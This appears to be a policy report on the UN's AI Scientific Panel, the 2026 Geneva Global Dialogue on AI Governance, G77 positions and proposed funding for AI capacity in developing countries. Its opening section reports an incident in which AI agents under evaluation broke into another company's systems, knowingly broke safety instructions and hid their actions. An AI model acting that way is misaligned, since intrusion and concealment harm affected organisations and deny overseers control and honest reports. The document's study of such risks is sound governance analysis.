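The Panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, the same day as the leaders' appeal for control of frontier AI, was almost entirely about safety. It dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. In July the Panel had listed the environment, child safety and governance instruments among likely subjects for its briefs. That list also omitted capacity-building, China's "core issue".

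According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel found that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable agents. Since a failure can spread across borders, it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which would apply equally to countries that build no AI.

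Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the Panel had treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. They argued that the system did what its developers had built it to do, because the developers had given agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules. They wanted the Panel to give more weight to legal liability. They also criticised it for describing agents as if they had motives, such as by writing that some had "willingly" accepted a sacrifice.

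The criticism of the language is fair, even though the Panel had explained that words such as "goal" were shorthand and that agents' behaviour follows from corporate choices. The larger objection is less convincing, because a company can be at fault for a security lapse and also use a training method that produces agents it cannot control. The Panel did discuss liability, and noted difficulties such as proving causation and covering very large losses. Developing countries face a further difficulty with enforcement. If a foreign company's agents damage a hospital's records in Kampala, a Ugandan court can award damages but may have no way to make the company pay.

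### Independence and the lack of recommendations

Tucker and colleagues also accused the Panel of "structural opacity". Others had doubted its independence before it existed. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reported that the UN office supporting the Panel would apparently depend on voluntary contributions, including from technology companies.

The donors named in the July report are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation. They include no AI company, which answers part of the concern, but also no developing country. According to the Fudan commentary, rich countries and a few foundations still pay for most of the international work meant to benefit the global South, and their support should bring shared ownership, not just the donors' agenda.

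The report asserts the Panel's independence but gives readers little means of checking it. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the UN University staff who helped draft the report answer to the Panel on content. But the report lists only members' names and nationalities, not their employers, and includes none of the declarations of interest they had to make. The Fudan commentary mentions with approval that one Chinese member, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. That experience is relevant, but readers of a chapter on market concentration should also know about it. The Panel described its text as a "broad consensus" without saying where members disagreed, and it did not set out the working procedures that the United Kingdom had asked for.

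None of this is evidence that anyone influenced the findings. A panel with American, Chinese, Russian and Iranian members would be hard for any one government to steer, and its conclusions about concentrated power and weak safeguards are awkward for the companies and countries that lead in AI. But claims about the Panel's work sometimes go too far. In a UN (2026) press release, Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called the realities of the AI divide "independently verified", although the Panel had compiled existing studies, including some by its own members, and had verified very little itself.

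Journalists at the July launch pressed the co-chairs about the lack of recommendations. One asked why the Panel had not called for an international body to examine models before their release. Another pointed out that climate scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had spent decades describing a problem without much effect. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the work "very politicized" and damage the Panel's ability to provide evidence. He said that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, as had happened to some extent when governments argued over IPCC summaries, and that the choices belonged to the Dialogue. Ressa said that the report was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it prescribed nothing.

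This is a good defence of the Panel's own restraint, particularly when the United States already suspects it of wanting to regulate. It works less well for the UN as a whole, because the Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules and at first produces only a summary by its co-chairs. The Panel also went beyond description, writing that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" and calling a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and frontier developers. It was more cautious on the AI divide, writing that a global fund, computing credits and joint doctoral programmes "may help". Guterres had no such limits on what he could say, and told governments "do not wait" at the launch, according to UN News.

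## The first Global Dialogue in Geneva, July 2026

Governments discussed the Panel's report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. They did not negotiate a text, and the Dialogue ended with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. The best evidence of what governments want is therefore what they wrote beforehand and said at the meeting.

### Preparation and the four clusters

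Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, chaired the Dialogue. The preparations took eight months and included consultations by theme, by region and online, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the meeting. The UN received 1,532 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent more than any other type of contributor, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026).

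Resolution 79/325 had given the Dialogue seven themes. The co-chairs grouped them into four clusters, according to the UN's website for the Dialogue, and a government and an outside organisation led each cluster.

| Cluster | Themes from the resolution |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity-building; open-source software, open data and open models |
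| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe systems; compatibility between different countries' rules |
| Human rights | Protection of human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

Safety comes first among the resolution's themes but third among the clusters. Aneja and Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation, took this order as a sign that the UN assumes more access to AI is always desirable. In their view, that assumption hides the question of who profits from spreading a "brittle and risky technology". The order alone is weak evidence for their reading, since every cluster had its own session.

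The co-chairs put open models under AI divides, as a means of catching up with richer countries. The misuse of such models belonged to the safety cluster, which met separately the next day. Separating the two discussions made it easy to avoid one of the few real conflicts between equity and safety.

### What the written submissions ranked first

Governments were the only group of contributors to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) and the South African news site IT-Online both reported this result, but neither gave the number of respondents who chose each theme. When Tanner and colleagues later asked a group of policy experts to discuss the "split", the wording had changed from "most other groups" to "nearly every other stakeholder group".

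The ranking probably comes from a single question on the UN's form. It asked which of the seven themes "reflect your priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity", and respondents could select up to four. The question and its limit appear both in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission from the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, and in the form that the OECD (2026) returned.

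If so, nobody had to put the themes in order, and a theme's rank reflects how many respondents in a group ticked it. Suppose eight of ten ministries tick both capacity-building and safety, one ticks only capacity-building, and one ticks neither. Capacity-building then comes first by nine to eight, although most of the ministries also want urgent action on safety. The CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, ticked capacity-building, safety, AI's wider implications and compatibility between rules, but not human rights, transparency or open source. Since every respondent had to omit at least three themes, the omissions may be more informative than which theme came first.

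The UN also asked about engagement "by your entity", so the answers may not show what respondents think the world needs most. A ministry that needs engineers has reason to tick capacity-building, and a research institute that tests models has reason to tick safety. Respondents may also have meant different things by safety, which covers online fraud as well as loss of control over AI. The CCIA wanted to discuss human rights and transparency under the heading "AI Safety".

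The ranking compares governments with companies, academics and civil society groups, not poor countries with rich ones. If no government sent more than one submission, governments accounted for at most an eighth of the total. Because more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa, many of the people who selected safety probably live in developing countries.

Capacity-building is very popular with the governments that answered, which is consistent with the number of sponsors for China's 2024 resolution. But the result does not show that those governments care less about safety than other contributors.

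### The two days in Geneva

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports the Summary's figures: more than 3,000 people took part, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries, but this may include people who came for the two other large technology meetings in Geneva that week. Even on the lower count, 42 more countries sent a delegation than had voted on the Panel's members in February.

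Aneja and Gupta described the United States as absent, or at best peripheral. Tanner and colleagues give a more specific and therefore more credible account, reporting that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House's science office, spoke for the country. The American government still made its lack of enthusiasm clear by sending an adviser to a meeting with dozens of ministers.

Guterres opened the meeting by naming safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as four priorities for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). He also announced a pledge on child safety and a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building.

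On the second day, UN officials presented an inventory of the organisation's existing AI initiatives. A UNESCO official counted 623 across 66 UN bodies, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the session, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Only 87 of them, about one in seven, involved more than one body. Software tools and research made up most of what the UN had produced, and training was much rarer.

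Travel was an obstacle for poorer delegations, and the Group of 77 had asked for help with it in April. The UN names four contributors to the support it arranged: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and one government, Slovakia, through its foreign ministry.

### The Group of 77's four requests

In the statement that Uruguay read out, the Group of 77 and China made four requests:

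- Capacity-building should become a permanent part of international cooperation. It should go beyond isolated training courses and strengthen universities, research centres and regulators, with technology transfer and fair access to data.
- Governments should put into practice the Secretary-General's options for voluntary financing.
- The Dialogue should arrange partnerships and technical help as well as discussions.
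- The Panel, the Dialogue and the UN's agencies should work together, so that evidence leads to decisions and decisions lead to practical support.

The four requests are modest, and none would limit what anyone may build or sell. In the second, the Group accepted the word "voluntary", which donors had won in the Compact. In the fourth, it asked for little more than good administration, and the UN's own inventory is strong evidence that this is needed. The first request comes closest to addressing safety because it mentions regulators, and a regulator with trained staff can also reject a dangerous system.

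The Group also proposed judging the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, finance, technology and partnerships, rather than by the number of meetings and statements. By this measure, a cheap supply of chips would count as a success even if the buyer had nobody to check the models that ran on them, but an agreement to have outsiders test every frontier model before its release would not count. The measure also fits badly with the Group's argument, in the same speech, that the next AI divide will be about the capacity to shape and govern the technology. Counting the regulators able to test a medical model would have matched that argument better.

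On safety, the Group called transparency, accountability, human oversight, safeguards against bias and respect for international law "essential", and added that these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries can implement them. That stated purpose suggests the Group was making a practical point, that a ministry without technical staff cannot oversee AI. The statement could also be a bargaining position, in which states that receive no help do not have to comply. In practice the two may not differ much, because a government that receives no support can cite that as its reason for not acting.

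The condition makes sense for duties that developing states would have to carry out themselves, but it does not explain why the Group asked for no duties on frontier developers. Chad and the Maldives would need no support for compulsory testing in California, which would burden them little apart from possible delays in getting new models. China is the main exception, since such a rule would apply to its companies too. China's position may therefore be a better explanation than poverty for why the Group did not ask for such duties, though it is also possible that nobody proposed the idea to the Group.

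### How other speakers differed

Roberto Viola of the European Commission, speaking for the European Union, said that frontier AI was reaching capabilities that had been unimaginable even a few weeks before. He offered to share the EU's experience with its risk-based law and to learn from others. The Group of 77 had asked for the means to govern AI, but his speech offered no money or computing power for developing countries.

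Strickland, the American speaker, emphasised adoption, economic growth and the preservation of liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. The United States and the Group of 77 both want people to use more AI, so the American position seems closer to the Group's than the European one does. But the Group wants the UN to organise help with adoption, while the United States had argued in February that the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

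Individual members of the Group of 77 disagreed more than their common statement suggests. Meutya Hafid, Indonesia's communications minister, put the AI divide at the centre of AI governance, said uniform rules for all countries were neither realistic nor fair, and ended her speech with the principle "capacity before compliance". Of all the speeches, hers is perhaps the clearest case of a government asking for help before rules. Yet Hafid also described a 2025 regulation under which Indonesia delays children's accounts on high-risk digital platforms until the age of 16. Platforms had reportedly deactivated 5 million accounts in five months. Indonesia evidently thinks a country can restrict technology companies before it becomes rich, but it objects to international rules that it would lack the means to follow.

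Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, said that African companies struggle to expand across borders "when every market has a different rulebook", and that the continent was already moving to harmonise regulation. For Rwanda, common rules serve development directly by creating a larger market. Thailand's minister also warned against fragmented rules, and invited other governments to use his country as a sandbox, a place to try out AI governance under supervision. Chile proposed a network of sandboxes under common rules. Its science minister wanted governance born "out of knowledge" and not out of fear.

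Iraq was more interested in limits on AI, although it had defended capacity-building on the Group's behalf a year earlier. Its communications minister named three pillars of AI governance. The first was to keep AI away from lethal weapons, a subject outside the Dialogue's mandate, the second was to protect families and children, and the third was to build capacity.

El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, described his country's choice to adopt AI rapidly. In the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides*, a transcript of that cluster's session, he said that an agreement with Elon Musk's company xAI gave every state-school pupil a free AI tutor. He also said that a telemedicine service, which he described as an AI platform, had provided 1.6 million consultations in six months. He acknowledged problems, recalling that pupils in mountain areas had played solitaire on their new laptops because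 they could not get online.

Shortly before Ulloa spoke, a UN disaster official told the same session that countries should not come to depend on technology they cannot examine, adapt or govern. El Salvador has an AI agency and laws on data protection and cybersecurity, so it has some protection. But the pupils would lose their tutors if xAI ended its offer, and the government has little to bargain with because the service is free.

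The Maldives' minister, speaking for around half a million people on 1,000 islands, said the AI divide was about people and skills as well as tools. He asked the countries at the frontier to build AI "as a bridge, not as a wall". He would judge success by whether a government on a small and distant island could put AI to work "safely for its people", a test that includes safety, unlike the Group's measure.

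These speeches are a small sample of a bloc with over 130 members, but they show that the Group's common position does not come from a shared view of regulation. Indonesia fears that rules will come before help, Rwanda fears a lack of common rules, and Iraq wanted to discuss limits that the Dialogue may not cover, but all three could support a statement about capacity.

### Whether the Group of 77 avoided human rights

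In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns compared the Geneva statements. They found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the Group of 77, Japan, Türkiye or the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia lead. The EU, Australia and Uruguay, by contrast, wanted AI "grounded in international human rights law". The three scholars concluded that governments are divided over a global approach based on human rights.

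They are right about the Group's text, which does not contain "human rights" or either of the other two words. The nearest passages concern bias, discrimination and "respect for international law", which includes human rights treaties, though the text does not say so.

The conclusion is less secure. The Group had referred to human rights in its statement of 13 May, less than two months earlier, so it has no settled policy of avoiding the term. Japan does not oppose human rights, yet its speech also omitted them, which suggests that a short speech can do so for ordinary reasons. The strongest evidence comes from Uruguay, whose delegation read out the Group's statement, which lacked the phrase, but used the phrase when speaking for Uruguay alone. Indonesia, another member, told the Dialogue that human rights must remain "at the heart of AI governance". The Group's positions contain only what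 no member blocks, so the omission could reflect objections from a few governments. It could also reflect a decision to use limited speaking time on capacity.

Development claims are usually made by states on richer states, whereas a person can make a human rights claim against their own government. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens therefore has good reason to prefer development claims. Civil society groups from developing countries were less willing to separate the two. Two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, called for AI led by the global South and for "rights-based development" in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026).

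### What the Co-Chairs' Summary treats as agreed

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September, according to Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They listed four areas of "emerging convergence", whose wording UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's technology office, reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that its opportunities are weighed against its risks and that countries gain capacity, "not access alone".
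- Persistent divides in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Investment, capacity-building and access to technology are therefore essential.
- Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
- Governing AI takes cooperation among countries and with companies and others, and the UN is unusually well placed to host it because every country can take part.

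These are the co-chairs' own observations, and no delegation had to approve them, which gave López and Tammsaar some freedom. In the second area, they called access to relevant technologies essential without adding "on mutually agreed terms", a condition that appears in both 2024 resolutions and in the Compact. Developing states may welcome the omission, but a government that insists on the condition can say it never agreed to drop it.

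The first two areas are close to the Group of 77's position. Ayalew and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the national statements. They thought universal access to AI, together with the capability to govern it, was the only recurring theme that could lead to commitments.

Safety is much less visible. None of the four areas mentions safe AI, testing, thresholds or incident reporting, although safety had its own cluster and the Panel had just warned that safeguards were falling behind. The first area presents risks as something to weigh against opportunities, and children are the only people the co-chairs single out for protection. Disagreement alone does not explain this, since the Group of 77 had recognised the importance of "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI, the EU had said much the same, and the Assembly had agreed on such language in 2024. The co-chairs may have found the general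 principle too familiar to list and anything more specific too contested.

Child protection was easier to agree on. Indonesia, Iraq and the EU all raised it, despite their different views on regulation, and the Center on International Cooperation identified it as a recurring theme in the summary. Rules about what children may use are easy to defend at home. In most developing countries, they also apply mainly to foreign companies, so they do little to limit national plans for AI.

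Five civil society coalitions had asked for far more in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published five weeks before the summary. They wanted the co-chairs to make a precautionary approach the baseline for developing and using AI. They also wanted a list of uses that warrant a ban or moratorium, including mass biometric surveillance, harmful social scoring and systems that meaningfully increase the threat from biological or nuclear weapons. None of this is among the four areas of convergence. The coalitions argued that the American-led resolution of 2024 already calls explicitly for prohibitions. That overstates the resolution, which calls for an end to the use of certain systems but does not ban them.

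Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the safety cluster and also went further than the co-chairs. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they wrote that developers should release new AI systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They also wanted developers to publish their safety protocols, and they wanted incidents monitored and reported after release. They proposed a common safety baseline for the UN, drawn from existing frameworks such as the OECD's principles and the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024.

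Bogantes Zamora and Finlay were generous in saying that Geneva had "handed us the roadmap", since none of their three rules for developers appears among the areas of convergence. Costa Rica belongs to the Group of 77, and its minister, Bogantes Zamora, saw no conflict between such rules and help for poorer countries. In the same article, she and Finlay asked for a trust fund to help governments, researchers and civil society groups with less money attend the Dialogue.

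Aneja and Gupta complained more broadly that the Dialogue had discussed harms without saying which companies and governments were responsible. They wanted compulsory disclosure, enforceable red lines and practical tools for regulators, such as standards for government purchasing. In Geneva, Aneja had called the lack of oversight capacity "one of the least-discussed AI divides", according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. She therefore objects to counting every new user of AI as progress, whether or not anyone can supervise the system, rather than to capacity-building itself.

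### One more session

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The UN calls the Dialogue a "recurring annual mechanism", but participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised pointed out that its present mandate covers only this one further session. Whether it continues depends on the review of the Compact. That review cannot take place before September 2027, although Tanner and colleagues write that it coincides with the May meeting. The New York session is therefore the last chance before the review to produce something that governments would want to keep.

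On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as the next co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They have less than seven months to prepare, and their task is harder than López and Tammsaar's was, because resolution 79/325 requires them to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The four areas of convergence are the obvious starting point. Delegations that want more capacity-building can quote two of them, but those that want tests before release will have to cite another text, such as the American-led resolution of 2024.

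## Who would pay for AI capacity: the proposed fund and the Chinese and American offers

UN members have had the Advisory Body's proposal for a global AI fund since 2024, but nobody is known to have pledged money to it. In July 2025 Guterres suggested starting with $1 billion to $3 billion, and by February 2026 he was asking for $3 billion. Meanwhile, China and the United States have made their own offers to developing countries, mostly outside the UN. China offers training, models that anyone can download and membership of a new international organisation. The United States mainly offers to sell its technology and to include partners in its supply chains.

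### The Secretary-General's plan

In the Compact, member states had asked Guterres for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building. He replied in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0 have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few experts and usually no AI strategy. Tier 1 countries run early trials in areas such as health and farming, and tier 4 countries train leading models. Tier 3 countries can attract investors, but a data centre in a tier 0 country would earn too little profit, so Guterres expected aid, philanthropy and the country's own revenue to fund the first steps there.

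The fund would start with the lowest tier and give each country a "minimum irreducible" capacity: some computing power, data, models and skilled people, a national strategy, and a part in international cooperation. Many countries would need to begin with the strategy, since 59 percent of UN members, and 84 percent of the least developed countries, had none in 2024. Guterres thought that $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries up to tier 1 in two to four years, roughly in line with the Advisory Body's estimate of $350 million to $1 billion a year. He expected most recipients to be least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states. An equal split among all 92 of these countries would give each about $11 million to $33 million, which would pay for courses, a strategy and some computing time but not a large data centre.

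Donors, UN agencies and representatives of the recipients would run the fund through a steering committee, and independent experts would assess proposals. Guterres took much of this design from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which releases money as countries reach agreed targets. Targets discourage waste, but they depend on accurate measurement. The report praises a German course for officials because over 87 percent of its graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". That figure is hard to believe, because few officials are in a position to implement a national strategy.

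Safety is a smaller part of this plan than of the original. The Advisory Body wanted the fund to pay for tools to test AI systems, but Guterres did not list them as part of the minimum capacity. He did expect trained officials to write better laws and guidelines on risk.

One objection to the proposed fund is that others already exist. A summit in Rwanda had just announced a $60 billion fund for Africa. Guterres answered that several such funds had been announced with no identified source of money. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still receive nothing.

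He also proposed two cheaper measures. Funders would meet on a common platform to compare their plans, and a network of national centres would help distribute gifts in kind, such as courses and computing credits. Companies might provide services at cost or below market rates in return for access to new markets and talent. Such a deal could help a ministry with no budget for computing, but it could also leave the ministry dependent on the company.

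### Where the money would come from

Guterres expected governments and foundations to provide most of the money, but he also listed several less common sources. Large technology companies could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would require $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $10 trillion at the lower rate. He suggested a similar donation from cryptocurrency exchanges.

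Guterres modelled the companies' donation on the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health organisation. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. This income is dependable largely because passengers in the participating countries have to pay the charge. Guterres proposed a similarly small percentage for the companies, but their contributions would be voluntary.

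AI development bonds are a stronger idea. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, already uses the method. Donor governments voluntarily sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, and Gavi can spend the proceeds at once. The donors' payments later go to the bondholders. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. But AI chips age quickly, so donors could still be paying for a computing cluster years after its owner had scrapped it.

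Guterres also suggested that creditors cancel debts if the debtor invests an equivalent sum in AI. A government that owes $20 million and must spend $20 million on AI instead has no more money for hospitals than before, so Guterres overstated the benefit when he described this as immediate relief for the debtor's budget. The government can spend the money at home, however, and its budget would get some relief if the creditor asked for a smaller investment.

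### Why "voluntary" matters

Every UN member owes a fixed share of the organisation's regular budget, and a member that falls far enough behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly. Donors to a voluntary fund decide each time whether to give, so a ministry that hires engineers on a two-year grant cannot be sure of paying them in the third year. Donors can also often "earmark" the money, or choose the project or country that receives it.

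The United States has insisted on the word "voluntary" most in technology transfer, where it protects the technology's owner. In October 2025, UN members were negotiating the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS+20). The United States proposed changing "mutually agreed terms" to "voluntary and mutually agreed terms" in at least three paragraphs of the draft, according to its edits published by UN DESA, the UN's economic and social department. The change would have made little legal difference, since both phrases require the owner's consent. It would mainly have made it harder to argue that governments should press their companies to agree.

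The Group of 77, by contrast, used its edits to the same draft, also on UN DESA's website, to ask the Secretary-General to propose a dedicated global fund, under the UN, for developing countries' digital capacities in general. It wanted flexible money without earmarks, and it repeated the old target that rich countries give 0.7 percent of their national income in aid. It also wrote that "market forces alone" could not guarantee developing countries a full part in the market for digital services. But the Group did not ask for compulsory payments to a fund, and it copied in a passage from 2005 about an "international voluntary 'Digital Solidarity Fund'". The Group was still asking for a fund twenty years later, which suggests that the earlier one had changed little.

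Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organisation, reports in *WSIS+20* (2025) that the United States opposed any new financial mechanism, while the European Union and others preferred to coordinate existing ones better. Cost does not fully explain the American opposition, because the delegation also reserved its position on the draft's whole section on AI, including a fellowship for officials and a research programme that the UN would have had to run within existing resources.

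Members settled the dispute in December in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, which invites ITU to set up an internal task force to study gaps in digital finance "within existing resources" and report in 2027. The sections on finance and AI do not mention a fund for AI. The United States did not get everything it wanted either. The passages on technology transfer still read "on mutually agreed terms", without "voluntary", and the document keeps the fellowship and research programme as possible tasks for the UN's own agencies.

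By July 2026 the Group of 77 was asking governments only to act on the Secretary-General's voluntary options. The South Centre went further, telling the Geneva meeting that technology transfer in AI "should be mandated". Donor governments have a practical objection to this as well as a political one. Private companies own most of the technology, so a government that accepted such a duty would have to buy it or force its companies to hand it over. The South Centre's demand for the fund is much easier to meet because it requires only money.

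### The fund at the end of 2026

At the launch of the Dialogue in September 2025, Guterres named policy, science and capacity as the three pillars of the UN's work on AI. Governments had just created the Dialogue for policy and the Panel for science, but they had only a list of options for capacity.

Guterres set the $3 billion target at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He called it "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). The comparison holds only for companies with revenue above $300 billion, but it does show that the obstacle is unwillingness to pay rather than a lack of money. In April the Group of 77 complained that the fund appeared to be missing from the plan for the Geneva meeting.

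In July Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). The network of centres was further along than the fund by then, and more than 20 countries, including China, had submitted nominations. This is unsurprising, since a government can nominate a university it already pays for.

Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The participants called on governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in the global South's AI capacity, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also proposed regional pools of graphics processors to give every country some basic computing power. Regional pools would suit small states that could never keep a large cluster busy on their own. But someone would still have to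 buy the processors, and the proposed fund is about to lose its main advocate, Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

Some non-Western countries share the blame with Western donors. The Group of 77 includes Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and works closely with China. Any of these countries could make the first pledge without waiting for the United States or the European Union, but none is known to have done so.

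### China's offers

China began to turn its 2024 resolution into a programme within three months. In September 2024 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented an action plan on AI capacity-building at the UN. The plan covered infrastructure, industry, training, data and safety, and China promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. That December China and Zambia started the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. A "group of friends" is an informal club of UN delegations that share an interest. It can coordinate speeches and organise workshops, but it has no power over its members. Zambia was a useful partner because its ambassador had just helped lead the negotiations on the Compact.

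The World AI Cooperation Organization is more ambitious. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. China's 2024 resolution had about five times as many sponsors (140 or more), but founding an organisation is a bigger step than sponsoring a non-binding resolution, and other states may join later. The number of signatories does not show how much members will pay or how much computing power or training they will get in return, which matters more for the AI divide.

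At the same conference, China's economic planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. It also published a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries. Ten days earlier in Geneva, a Chinese government research institute had invited organisations around the world to pool their resources for evaluating models. That invitation could be valuable to a ministry that cannot test AI on its own, as long as the ministry is also allowed to test Chinese models and publish what it finds.

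Tanner and colleagues see a Chinese ambition to build an "alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. There is good reason to think so, since an organisation based in Shanghai gives China more influence than its one vote among 193 at the UN. However, China still works with the UN. It nominated a centre for the UN's network, and Guterres spoke at the opening of the conference where the 29 countries signed.

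China's most useful contribution may come from its companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek and others have released many open-weight models, which a university in Lusaka can use without an agreement with Beijing. Running them still takes machines, electricity and engineers, so open models help a tier 2 country much more than a tier 0 one. The companies could also stop publishing their best models.

### The American offers

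President Trump ordered an AI export programme in July 2025. Through the programme, groups of American companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications, and federal agencies can support the sales with loans and guarantees. A complete package could save a government with few engineers a lot of work. But the government would have to pay for it, and Guterres had warned that countries in the two lowest tiers find it extremely hard to borrow. The packages must also comply with American export controls, so the American government keeps some control over who receives the chips.

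Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, covers supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Its members sign a non-binding declaration. Ten new partners joined at its second summit, in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Five of the new partners, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama, belong to the Group of 77. Costa Rica had co-led the UN negotiations on the Panel, and El Salvador's ambassador was about to co-chair the Dialogue, so these governments evidently saw no conflict between working with the United States and supporting the UN's new bodies.

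Countries can join a supply chain only if they have something to contribute. Chile has copper and lithium, and Panama has its canal and ports. A poor country with no important minerals, factories or shipping routes has much less to offer, although it may need computing power more than they do.

The American money so far is modest, and it will not pay for training regulators or running AI models. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, according to Tanner and colleagues. Even if each reached the maximum, the total would be $150 million, a twentieth of what Guterres wants for the fund. The money would pay for a system that tracks where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with a trial in Panama. Faster customs may eventually make equipment cheaper.

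The United States and 34 other countries also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership at the June summit, endorsing a "pro-growth approach" to AI. It had slightly more signatories than China's new organisation, but the two numbers are not comparable because a joint statement requires almost nothing of its signatories, while an international organisation needs a budget, staff and rules.

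### The hold on Anthropic's models

Within days of the summit, the American offer looked less dependable because the Trump administration had held back the latest models of Anthropic, a leading American AI company. In an article for the Brookings Institution on 1 July, Cameron Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, called this an "embargo" and argued that it had badly damaged the government's hopes of exporting American AI. The restriction also fitted poorly with Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

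Kerry is an American critic of the policy, so his article is not evidence of what partner governments concluded. But the policy still poses a risk to them. Suppose a health ministry has built its triage service on an American model and planned to move to the next version. If Washington holds that version back, the ministry, which had no part in that decision, has to stay on the old one or start again with another supplier. It would face the same problem even if Washington had a sound security reason for the hold.

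Less than a week after Kerry's article, Guterres called in Geneva for developing countries to have "locked-in access" to AI, according to Tanner and colleagues' summary. In September, Macron called for every region to have its own computing power. He also wanted each to develop its own large language models, according to Global Times, a Chinese newspaper. The hold probably made the case for independence easier to explain, but his speech does not show that it changed anyone's policy, because France had wanted European AI long before the hold.

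### The three routes compared

| | UN fund | Chinese offers | American offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money by late 2026 | Target of $3 billion; no known pledge | Mostly help in kind, such as training and open models | Up to $150 million for tracking supply chains; loans and guarantees for exports |
| Most likely to benefit | The poorest countries | Countries with some engineers and computing power | Countries that can pay, or that have minerals, factories or ports |
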